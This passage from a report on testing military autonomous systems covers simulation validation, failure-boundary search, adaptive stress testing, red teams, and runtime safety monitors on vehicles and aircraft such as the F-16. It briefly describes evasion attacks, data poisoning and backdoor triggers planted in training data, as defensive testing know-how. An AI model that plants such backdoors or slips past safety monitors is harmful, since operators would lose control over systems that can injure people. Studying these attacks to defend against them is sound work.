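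Independence is the easiest assumption to break without noticing. The National Research Council thought the armor tests probably violated it. Testers heat the clay behind the plates, and the council strongly suspected that clay 10 minutes out of the oven would give systematically different dents from clay 40 minutes out. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) describes Army tests in which testers did not always calibrate the clay properly and one day left it exposed to rain. Wet clay could have shifted the results for every plate tested that day in the same direction, in which case they would contain less information than the same number of independent results.

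The same thing can happen on a driving range. Suppose a team runs the supply vehicle 300 times in one week, on one range, and it stops every time. According to the rule of three, its failure rate is below 1 percent. But in one week out of ten, the grass beside the track has dried to the color of the uniforms, and the detector misses half the soldiers. It misses none in the other weeks. Over the year, the vehicle therefore fails in 5 percent of encounters.

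If the 300 encounters had taken place at random times during the year, the chance of seeing no failure would have been 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 million. Because they all took place in one week, it was 90 percent, the chance of picking a week with green grass. For this cause of failure, the 300 runs amount to a single trial. With the same amount of driving, the team could have made ten runs in each of 30 randomly chosen weeks and had a 96 percent chance of seeing the vehicle fail.

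## Simulation and the deliberate search for failures

A full test of the supply vehicle's stopping claim takes 95,840 runs and about 22 months on a range. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds, a hundred computers can run the same number in under three hours. Testers can also repeat collisions between the vehicle and a soldier without injuring anyone. But the results are evidence about the real vehicle only to the extent that the simulated vehicle, soldier and road behave like real ones.

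### Live, virtual and constructive testing

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense classifies tests by how much of the scene is real. Live testing uses actual equipment in a real place, for example by driving the supply vehicle at a dummy. Virtual testing uses simulated equipment and surroundings, often with a real person at the controls, such as a remote supervisor who watches simulated video at her usual console. In constructive testing, everything is simulated, as in a batch of 10,000 computed encounters.

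Testers can also mix the three. For example, the real vehicle drives down an empty track while a computer draws a soldier into its camera images. The brakes, the gravel and the shaking of the camera are real, nobody is in danger, and the soldier drops flat at the same moment in every run. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a tool called TACE for mixed tests of Air Force vehicles. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, TACE sits between a vehicle's autonomy software and its safety-critical controls. It monitors the commands going to the autopilot and passes data such as position and speed back to the autonomy software.

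The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as the system matures. It also warns that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster can make the results less realistic. If each encounter lasts a minute and the supply vehicle's software can't run faster than real time, the three hours become 16.

### Checking a simulation against field trials

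Manual 5000.101 requires verification, validation and accreditation of any simulation that complements live data in an operational evaluation. Verification includes checking that the simulation solves the braking equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with the real world. Accreditation is an official's decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated purpose. The Department of Defense also requires testers to track the hardware and software versions in the simulation, because a simulation that closely matched last month's detector may not match this month's.

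To validate the supply vehicle's simulation, a team pairs each field trial with a simulated run under the same conditions. The obvious output to compare is the margin left between bumper and dummy. The team should also compare the steps that lead to it, because two errors can cancel each other out. In the example below, the simulated detector notices the soldier two meters too late, and the simulated brakes are too strong, slowing the vehicle by 5.2 meters per second every second instead of 4:

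| | Real, 30 km/h | Simulated, 30 km/h | Real, 40 km/h | Simulated, 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 20.0 m | 18.0 m | 20.0 m | 18.0 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 12.8 m | 10.8 m | 21.0 m | 17.4 m |
| Margin | 7.2 m | 7.2 m | −1.0 m | 0.6 m |

At 30 km/h, the top speed in the field trials, the simulated and real margins match exactly. At 40 km/h, a speed the unit might later ask about, the simulated vehicle stops in time but the real one hits the soldier. Comparing detection and braking distances separately would have exposed both errors at 30 km/h. Even when every step matches, the comparison covers only the tested conditions. A simulation that is accurate on dry gravel may have the wrong friction for mud.

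Many analysts test whether real and simulated results differ significantly, which makes an inaccurate simulation more likely to pass when the team collects little data. Suppose a team has five pairs of runs, and the simulated margin is 1.5 meters too long on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 meters between pairs. The difference isn't significant at the 5 percent level, so a badly optimistic simulation passes. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the error is small. The team decides in advance what average error it can accept, say one meter either way, and the whole confidence interval for the error must fit within that range. With 20 pairs, an average error of 0.3 meters and the same standard deviation, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9 meters, and the simulation passes.

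Averages reveal little about near misses. Suppose the real vehicle stops with less than a meter to spare in 10 percent of runs and the simulated one never does, but the other results agree. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare whole distributions, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. With 40 field trials and 1,000 simulated ones, it detects a difference at the 5 percent level only if that gap exceeds about 0.22, so it will usually miss this difference. Counting near misses would reveal it, because four in 40 real runs and none in 1,000 simulated runs are very unlikely to be due to chance.

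The manual requires test strategies to include simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. This is sensible, but those are also the conditions with the fewest field trials to check a simulation against. The Department of Defense uses the term "reality gap" for the problems that arise when a simulated environment leaves out real-world uncertainties and interactions. For a camera-based system, the gap can lie in the images, since a detector may respond differently to the texture of a computer-drawn poncho than to that of real cloth. Simulation is therefore most safely used to find conditions worth testing on the range.

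### Searching for a performance boundary

A space-filling design spreads its runs evenly, so most of them fall where the vehicle stops easily or has no chance of stopping. An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. The testers run a first set of scenarios and fit a model, often the Gaussian-process model described earlier, to predict performance between them. They then run the next scenario where the model predicts an abrupt change in performance or where its predictions are very uncertain, refit the model, and repeat until they run out of time.

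This saves runs when testing the supply vehicle, whose camera is blinded by the sun below 8 degrees. Suppose the vehicle has stopped with the sun at 10 degrees and hit the dummy at 5. A run halfway between, at 7.5 degrees, ends in a collision. The next two runs, at 8.75 and about 8.1 degrees, each halve the remaining interval, and the vehicle stops both times. These three runs place the boundary between 7.5 and 8.1 degrees. Evenly spaced runs from 0 to 60 degrees would need about 96 intervals for the same precision. But the team can only close in on the boundary once it has a run on each side, so it also has to use some runs to explore untested conditions.

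APL built this method into its Range Adversarial Planning Tool. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the tool and defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. The tool scores each possible scenario by combining the fitted model's slope and uncertainty, and runs the highest-scoring ones. It doesn't need access to the autonomy software's code.

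One example is a simulated undersea vehicle that has to cross a two-kilometer area, reach a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. Each scenario has six inputs, the east and north coordinates of three square obstacles that are each 400 meters wide. The outputs are whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it got back. If the software estimates that the remaining route is too long for the battery, the vehicle heads for the recovery point, so moving an obstacle slightly can turn a success into an abandoned mission. Testing every combination of ten values per coordinate would take a million simulations, and a simulated mission can last several hours.

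After the search, a second program groups runs with the same outcome and looks for neighboring runs with different outcomes. Such pairs are good candidates for live tests because they show what changes the vehicle's behavior. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) also sort the scenarios by how well they reveal such changes. A live run near the boundary between two outcomes also tests the simulation, since even a small modeling error can put the chosen scenario on the wrong side of that boundary.

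Mullins and colleagues measured the accuracy of their method on three artificial functions because they knew exactly where the boundaries were. On a function with sharp steps and two inputs, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many runs as a Latin hypercube. They tested the grouping program separately on large, evenly spread samples. With two inputs and 5,000 runs, one version found 88 percent of the boundary cases and no false ones, but with three inputs it found only 61 percent, even with 15,000 runs. Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that the number of cases still grows exponentially as inputs are added, though their search does better than even sampling. The supply vehicle has at least ten factors, so testers would have to choose a few for each search.

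When the result is only pass or fail, the fitted model can predict the probability of failure directly. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an automated car approaching a traffic jam. In its 2025 autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense listed boundary search as a recommended method, with APL's tool as an example, and noted that it requires sufficiently representative models and simulations.

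### The most likely way to fail

Some accidents depend on a sequence of events, such as a soldier standing, dropping flat and then crawling. A search through such sequences can almost always find a collision, because a simulated soldier can throw himself under the vehicle's wheels at the last moment. Engineers learn more from plausible accidents, so adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

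Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft comes too close. The failure they looked for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search gives each simulated encounter a score:

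> score = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ + R if the aircraft nearly collide, or − d if they don't

*p₁* to *pₙ* are the likelihoods of the successive steps in the encounter, *R* is a reward for reaching a failure, and *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the likelihoods, so a sequence of ordinary maneuvers scores higher than a bizarre one. The distance term guides the search before it finds a failure, because a near miss scores higher than a wide one.

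Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as compiled software whose internal state they could not see, and they did not control the pilots' maneuvers directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search instead chooses seeds, the starting numbers from which a simulator generates its random events. A tree search tries different seeds at each step and returns more often to the sequences that have scored well, while still trying some new ones.

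Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data, and found near collisions in 18. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilots had reacted, so an aircraft told to climb was by then below the other one. Ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time. In 100 encounters with three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25. Some of these came from a flaw the developers already knew about. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and end up with the same instruction.

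The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They kept 27,000 sequences from 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of these contained such a failure. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. They were reassured that this agreed with other evidence that ACAS X is safer. The counts are weak evidence on their own, because they depend on how the search works and the 28 failures came from only ten starting positions. Individual cases are more useful to a designer. In some, ACAS X failed because it warned pilots later than TCAS did, although warning later also avoids many unnecessary alerts.

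When a search finds no failure, as in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, one may still exist. Formal verification can rule out failures in a model of the system by proving mathematically that the model never reaches a forbidden state. Lee and colleagues note, however, that this becomes very difficult for large systems and often requires a simplified model. For the supply vehicle, engineers might prove that the braking logic always reacts when a person is reported, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that shows a person.

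### From failures found to a failure rate

The search found near collisions in 18 percent of two-aircraft encounters. This overstates how often ACAS X fails, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the aircraft towards each other. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran almost six million simulated encounters with a later version of ACAS X, the probability of a near collision was about 0.017 percent, compared with about 0.022 percent for TCAS on the same encounters.

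Testers can still estimate a failure rate after concentrating on difficult scenes, if they know how common those scenes are in use. Suppose a search shows that the supply vehicle has trouble at night when another truck's headlights shine from behind the soldier. Such scenes make up 2 percent of real encounters. The team draws 500 new runs at random from these scenes and 500 from all the others:

| | Headlights behind the soldier | All other encounters |
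|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 2% | 98% |
| Failures | 10 in 500 | 0 in 500 |
| Estimated failure rate | 2% | 0% |
| 95% upper limit | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Upper limit × share of use | 0.07% | 0.59% |

The raw failure rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent, but this overstates the rate in real use because half the runs came from rare scenes. Importance reweighting corrects for this by multiplying each failure by the scene's share of real use divided by its share of the test. Scenes with headlights make up 2 percent of real use but 50 percent of the test, so each of the 10 failures counts as 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04. The estimated failure rate is therefore 10 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04 percent.

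That is one collision in 2,500 encounters, but the test does not support a claim that low. By the rule of three, 500 clean runs show only that the failure rate in the other scenes is below about 0.6 percent. Those scenes make up 98 percent of use, so uncertainty about them affects the overall estimate far more than the headlight results do. A combined 95 percent upper limit, which allows for error in both groups, is about 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125. A single failure among the other scenes would have a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 and would raise the estimate almost sixfold.

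Random sampling is less likely to find a rare failure, but a clean test gives a lower upper limit on the failure rate. If the team had drawn all 1,000 runs at random from real use, only about 20 would have involved headlights, and there would have been a 67 percent chance of seeing no failure. The upper limit after a clean test would have been 0.3 percent, less than half the team's actual limit. A team that wants both a repair list and a low limit needs both kinds of run. Here, another 2,000 clean runs in ordinary scenes would lower the limit for those scenes from 0.6 to 0.12 percent.

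The new runs have to be random because an adaptive search keeps returning to places where the vehicle has already failed. The share of failures in its runs therefore reflects how well the search works, and testers can't reweight that share unless they know how likely the search was to choose each scenario. The 2 percent share is also an estimate, and the expected failure rate will be higher if the unit meets headlights more often than that.

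A commander can use the reweighted figure to estimate how many collisions to expect. But if scenes with headlights are part of the operating envelope, a 2 percent failure rate in them refutes the stopping claim, however rare those scenes are.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

All these calculations assume that the frequency of a scene does not depend on the vehicle's weaknesses. That is true of fog, but an enemy who learns that headlights confuse the supply vehicle can park a truck behind the place where soldiers cross the road. The relevant failure rate is then 2 percent instead of 0.04 percent. If all ten failures occurred with the lights at one particular height, the enemy can use that height every time, and the rate may approach 100 percent. Against such an enemy, the vehicle has no fixed failure probability, because the result depends on what the enemy knows, what resources it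 has and what it has already tried.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the best-known example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was testing a robot built to detect people. Its engineers spent six days improving the detector while Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, they parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up dressed in fir branches. The robot detected none of the eight.

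Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and it isn't a controlled experiment, but it shows how little the first six days had established. The detector had learned what walking people look like. More walking would have given a more precise measure of its accuracy without revealing the weakness, and a tester listing factors in a table would not have included somersaults. The Marines needed only permission to try whatever they liked, not access to the software or knowledge of machine learning.

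An attacker can also design an object or pattern to mislead a vision model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) cites research in which a classifier misidentified altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Physical attacks are harder than changing pixels in a file because the object has to work at different distances, from different angles and in changing light. Testers should therefore try promising attacks outdoors and measure how often they work.

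In a backdoor attack, an enemy tampers with the training data long before the battle so that the model fails only when it encounters a certain trigger, such as a particular mark on a jacket. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger, and the National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible trigger. They recommend protecting the data and monitoring the model in use. Testers can plant a backdoor themselves and check whether the monitor detects the resulting failure. The National Academies also caution that ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding software and networks may be more dangerous than these newer methods.

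Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Poisoning corrupts the data used to build or test a model, evasion deceives the model in use, and interrogation and extraction get information out of it. The manual doesn't set a standard for how skilled the attackers must be.

DARPA has funded research on both defending and attacking AI systems. Its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, developed defenses against deceptive inputs and tools for evaluating them. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which followed in 2025, aims to create a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with the skills and tools to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Testing under these conditions makes sense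 because defenses and attacks that work on a standard set of images may fail on a moving vehicle.

### What a red team's results support

One success by a red team proves that the tested version has a weakness and puts an upper limit on the resources needed to exploit it. If three privates with a cardboard box can reach the supply vehicle undetected after an afternoon's practice, an enemy needs no more than that. Testers should record the time, materials and information the team used, because these determine which enemies could do the same. If the team succeeded in a simulation, it has to repeat the attack on the range, since it may have exploited a flaw in the simulation.

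When testers deliberately search for failures, the number they find doesn't give the system's failure rate. A robot that detected none of eight Marines may still detect other people. A red team that succeeds in 5 of 50 attempts may have spent the first 45 learning how, so its later attempts could succeed more than 10% of the time.

A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence than it seems to. Suppose a team tries 300 different tricks, chosen at random from everything an enemy might attempt, and none works. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the share of tricks that work. But if the true share is 1 percent, an enemy who tries another 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it against every vehicle with the same software. No real team can sample an enemy's options at random, and the Department of Defense lists false assumptions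 about the adversary as a limitation of adversarial testing.

A red team's access to the system matters as much as its effort. A team with a copy of the detector may succeed where one that sees only the vehicle's behavior fails, because it can try millions of patterns on the copy without being noticed. The enemy may get such a copy from an uncrewed vehicle that breaks down near the front, so at least one red team should have the software.

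Fixing a failure found in testing creates the same problem as reusing a secret test set. Developers who learn about the cardboard box can add pictures of moving boxes to the training data, and the detector will then catch the same Marines using the same box. To learn whether the detector has become harder to deceive, testers need a new team that is free to try other tricks.

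## Safety limits enforced while the system runs

The supply vehicle will eventually meet a scene that its detector gets wrong, however long testers search for such scenes. Runtime assurance limits the harm by using simpler equipment to check the system's actions during use and override dangerous ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts. A primary controller, which may be a trained model or a human, proposes an action. A runtime monitor works out whether the action would bring the system too close to a safety limit. If it wouldn't, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a switch gives control to a backup controller, which does something simple, such as braking.

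In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense calls this equipment a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that it always responds the same way to the same inputs. The department recommends wrappers partly because testers can try riskier maneuvers when the vehicle is protected.

### Why this could shorten testing

If the primary controller can't push the system past the limit, engineers need strong evidence only for the monitor, the switch and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues argue that checking safety this way gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when they change the controller. This would save a great deal of testing for the supply vehicle, whose count of clean runs otherwise restarts at zero after every software repair.

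The argument holds fully only for a monitor that never fails. Suppose the supply vehicle's monitor fails to act in 1 of 1,000 dangerous situations, whatever their cause. If the controller creates such a situation in 1 of 100 encounters, the vehicle hits a soldier in 1 of 100,000 encounters. If developers then retrain the controller and the new version creates one in half of its encounters, the collision rate rises to 1 in 2,000, even though the monitor has not changed. Testers therefore need to measure how often each new version triggers the backup. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

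### The stopping distance

A vehicle can be doomed before it has hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no brakes can save. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still prevent the collision. For the supply vehicle, this depends on the stopping distance:

> stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the deceleration. With the half-second delay and 4 m/s² deceleration of the brakes described earlier, the stopping distance is about 12.8 meters from 30 km/h and 2.4 meters from 10 km/h. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.83 meters between checks at 30 km/h. At that speed, the monitor therefore has to brake whenever a soldier is less than 13.7 meters ahead.

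These figures apply to dry gravel. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 21.5 meters to stop. If the monitor still brakes at 13.7 meters, the vehicle will hit the soldier at about 20 km/h. Engineers could make the monitor always assume a wet road, but it would have to brake at 22.3 meters. If the soldier first comes into view at 25 meters, that leaves only a third of a second to detect him.

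The monitor also needs a rule for ending the intervention. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger seems to be over, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition. In the accident described earlier, the vehicle stopped for a soldier, lost track of him when he dropped flat, and drove on. A latched monitor would have kept the brakes on until a remote supervisor confirmed the path was clear.

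### Proving that the monitor works

A monitor also needs checking, but it can be simple enough to verify formally, using a mathematical proof that becomes very difficult for large systems. Suppose the supply vehicle never exceeds 30 km/h and the monitor lets it drive on only when the soldier is at least 13.7 meters away. By the next check, the vehicle has moved at most 0.83 meters, so it still has the 12.8 meters it needs to stop. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the vehicle can always stop in time.

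This short proof covers every command the controller could give, which no number of test runs can do. For more complicated switching logic, engineers can use model checking, in which a program explores all the states that a model of the system can reach. They also have to verify the code, since a programmer can implement a correct rule incorrectly.

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s², that they act within half a second and that the soldier stands still. A soldier walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers almost 4 meters while it stops, so the monitor would have to brake earlier. Testers can measure the brakes on a range with relatively few runs, because braking performance varies smoothly with load and road surface. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach as assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove what each component does if its inputs meet stated conditions, then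 check that other components meet those conditions.

Engineers also have to state the right property. A monitor could satisfy "brake before reaching a person" and then release the brake a second too early. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

### Failures that controller and monitor share

The proof also assumes that the monitor has the soldier's correct position. The stopping-distance formula doesn't help if the monitor fails to detect the soldier, so the monitor needs its own detector. If the controller and monitor each missed 1 percent of the time, independently of each other, both would miss together 1 time in 10,000. As with the pair of detectors discussed earlier, a shared weakness can make joint misses far more common than that.

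If the detectors' misses were independent, the team would need 47 encounters per combination of conditions, instead of 2,995, to support a joint miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. Both detectors would have to detect the soldier in all 47.

But suppose dust is the only cause of misses and blinds both detectors in 1 of 200 encounters. The vehicle then still has a 79 percent chance of passing the 47-encounter test, even though it hits five times as many soldiers as the claim allows. The team therefore can't assume that the detectors fail independently and then use the short test to confirm it.

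Engineers can reduce shared failures by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as radar, which works in dust that blocks a camera. The monitor and the system it checks may still share a power supply, a speed sensor and the brakes. A bumper switch doesn't need to recognize anyone, but it acts only after the vehicle has touched the soldier, when the stopping claim is already false.

Another option is to make the monitor require evidence that the road is clear, instead of evidence that someone is on it. If the monitor can confirm only *d* meters of clear road, the highest safe speed is:

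> v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

When dust reduces the confirmed distance to 6 meters, the vehicle has to slow to about 19 km/h, or a little less to allow for the time between checks. This keeps it from going too fast to stop for a soldier hidden by the dust. The sensor can still mistake a prone soldier in a poncho for bare ground, so the team has to test for that error.

Slowing down is also less disruptive than a full stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that choose the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed, while simpler monitors switch abruptly to the backup. Both kinds can intervene unnecessarily, which adds to the delays caused when the controller itself halts needlessly.

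### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since late 2014 in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors a human pilot. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

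In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may be more recent. A count of saves shows that the system works in real emergencies, but it can't give a failure rate because it leaves out times when the system should have acted and didn't.

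Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 development test flights. If the recoveries were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560. But recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft and many other conditions. Counting each flight as a single trial raises that limit to about 3 percent.

The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

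In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the researchers counted an automatic recovery as false if it started more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. A later recovery doesn't count as false, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The military aviation site Fighter Sweep quotes a pilot who counted three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 hours of his squadron's flying. He still wished the Air Force had fielded the system in 2011. Three events are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 110 hours to one in 1,600. Pilots also complained about recoveries during strafing, when they deliberately dive at the ground.

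A version that NASA designed for light aircraft had far more trouble with nuisance activations. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) found that it protected the aircraft in 98.5 percent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when they ran it on recorded data from over 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in more than 30 percent of them, especially near airports. Testing only how well it protected the aircraft would have made it look nearly ready for use.

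Pilots also want to be able to override the system, which can reduce protection. Mark Skoog, who worked on early tests, recalled in a text published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds. The F-16 system lets the pilot interrupt a recovery.

Auto GCAS has two advantages over the supply vehicle's monitor. Engineers can map mountains in advance because they don't move. The pilot and the monitor also fail for largely different reasons, since a turn that makes the pilot faint doesn't disable the computer. They still share some equipment. A faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not activate when a subsystem it relies on has failed. On the supply vehicle, a failed sensor should usually trigger a stop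 instead.

The method is spreading to other aircraft. It moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

### AI pilots in the X-62A and VENOM aircraft

Software flies the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind modified F-16, while a human monitors it. According to DARPA (2026), its flights proved that an AI agent, here a program that controls the aircraft, can fly a fighter in a dogfight. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis : un F-16 de combat piloté par l'intelligence artificielle réussit son vol* (2026) dates the first such dogfight against a human-piloted F-16 to September 2023.

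In a later project, Have Remy, AI agents practiced evading simulated missiles. According to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*, engineers developed the agents in simulation and flew only the best ones. Pilots took off, used a tablet to hand control to the agent, and stood by to take control back. This arrangement suits software that changes often, because a pilot can take over from a new version without knowing how it works.

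The VENOM program extends these tests to standard F-16s. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that, after ground tests and simulations dating back to 2024, pilots first flew the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that it worked safely. In July, an AI agent took control in the air while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. DARPA says the pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch, and that the modification left the jet's core software unchanged. Much of the existing evidence about the ordinary aircraft should therefore still apply.

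The flights show that the equipment works in the air, but they reveal little about how safely the agent flies. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that no information has emerged about how long the agent had control or which maneuvers it performed. It would be even more useful to know how many times the pilot had to intervene. When a flight ends safely because the pilot took over, testers should record both a success for the test team and a failure for the agent.

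A human monitor is also slow. If a pilot needs three seconds to notice an error and take over, an aircraft in a dive as steep as the one in 2016 would lose about 2,700 feet before the recovery began. A test team can allow for this by keeping the agent well above the ground. DARPA expects the work to support uncrewed aircraft. These will have no pilot on board to take over, so their developers will need an automatic monitor and separate evidence that it works.

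### Which limits a monitor can enforce

Runtime assurance works best for limits on quantities that a sensor can measure directly, such as altitude, speed, distance and position. Engineers also need to predict how the system will move, and there must be a safe state that the backup can bring it to. A ground vehicle can usually stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in flight, can circle.

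A monitor can keep a small drone from crossing a geographic boundary by turning it in time. At 50 meters per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the drone has a turning radius of about 255 meters. With a one-second delay, the monitor has to start the turn at least 305 meters before the boundary. The calculation is easy to check, but the monitor also needs to know the drone's position. If the controller and the monitor use the same satellite receiver, an enemy who falsifies the signal can send the drone across the boundary without either detecting it.

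Enforcing several safety limits at once is harder than enforcing one. The Department of Defense warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. For example, the supply vehicle may have to brake for a soldier while a loaded truck follows eight meters behind, and under fire, stopping may put the platoon at risk. The monitor also adds cost and parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough.

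A rule against firing on friendly forces is a poor limit for a monitor to enforce, because no sensor measures allegiance. The monitor would need either another trained model, which would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first, or a signal such as the identification reply that the Tornado failed to send. It would also have no action that is always safe, since holding fire protects a friend but may let an enemy kill the crew. Limits on which tools a software agent may use are easier to check, although a permitted tool can still do harm.

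A monitor can enforce a related limit that it can measure, for example by blocking a weapon from firing outside a marked area. This protects friendly soldiers only if they stay out of the area, so someone has to know where they are and update the boundary when they move.

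## The operator as part of the system under test

If the supply vehicle's remote supervisor misreads dark, grainy video and releases the latched brakes too early, the vehicle can drive over a prone soldier even though the monitor worked as designed. The collision rate depends on the supervisor as well as the equipment. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires testers to examine the tasks, usability, accuracy and response time of the human and machine together. It also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

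Making a model more accurate can make the team of model and supervisor perform worse. Suppose the detector misses 10 soldiers in 100, and a supervisor who has learned to watch closely catches eight of those 10, so the team misses two. Developers then improve the detector until it misses only four. The supervisor now rarely sees an error, pays less attention and catches only one of the four, so the team misses three. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that supports this mechanism, which found that people over-relied on consistently accurate automation more often than on automation whose accuracy varied.

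An operator can also make a system less accurate than the machine would be alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face. An aid with more than 90.5 percent accuracy improved people's results, but the teams still did worse than the aid alone. Participants overturned its correct decisions and failed to correct its errors. Testers therefore need results for the operator alone, the machine alone and the two together.

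### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, which *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) describes as a user's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system". Reliance is behavior, such as releasing the brakes without checking the video. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) urge testers to look beyond trustworthiness and study how people come to trust the technology.

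In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, American service members were often skeptical about operating alongside AI, but their behavior may not match their attitude. A skeptical supervisor with three other vehicles to watch may still accept whatever the machine reports.

Trust is calibrated when an operator relies on the system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. A calibrated supervisor accepts "path clear" quickly on open gravel by day, where the detector rarely errs, and studies the video on dusty nights. If she relies on the detector equally in both situations, she isn't calibrated, even if her average reliance seems right.

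Over-reliance is often called automation bias. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, measure both kinds of error from behavior:

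> Misuse = wrong cues accepted ÷ wrong cues seen
>
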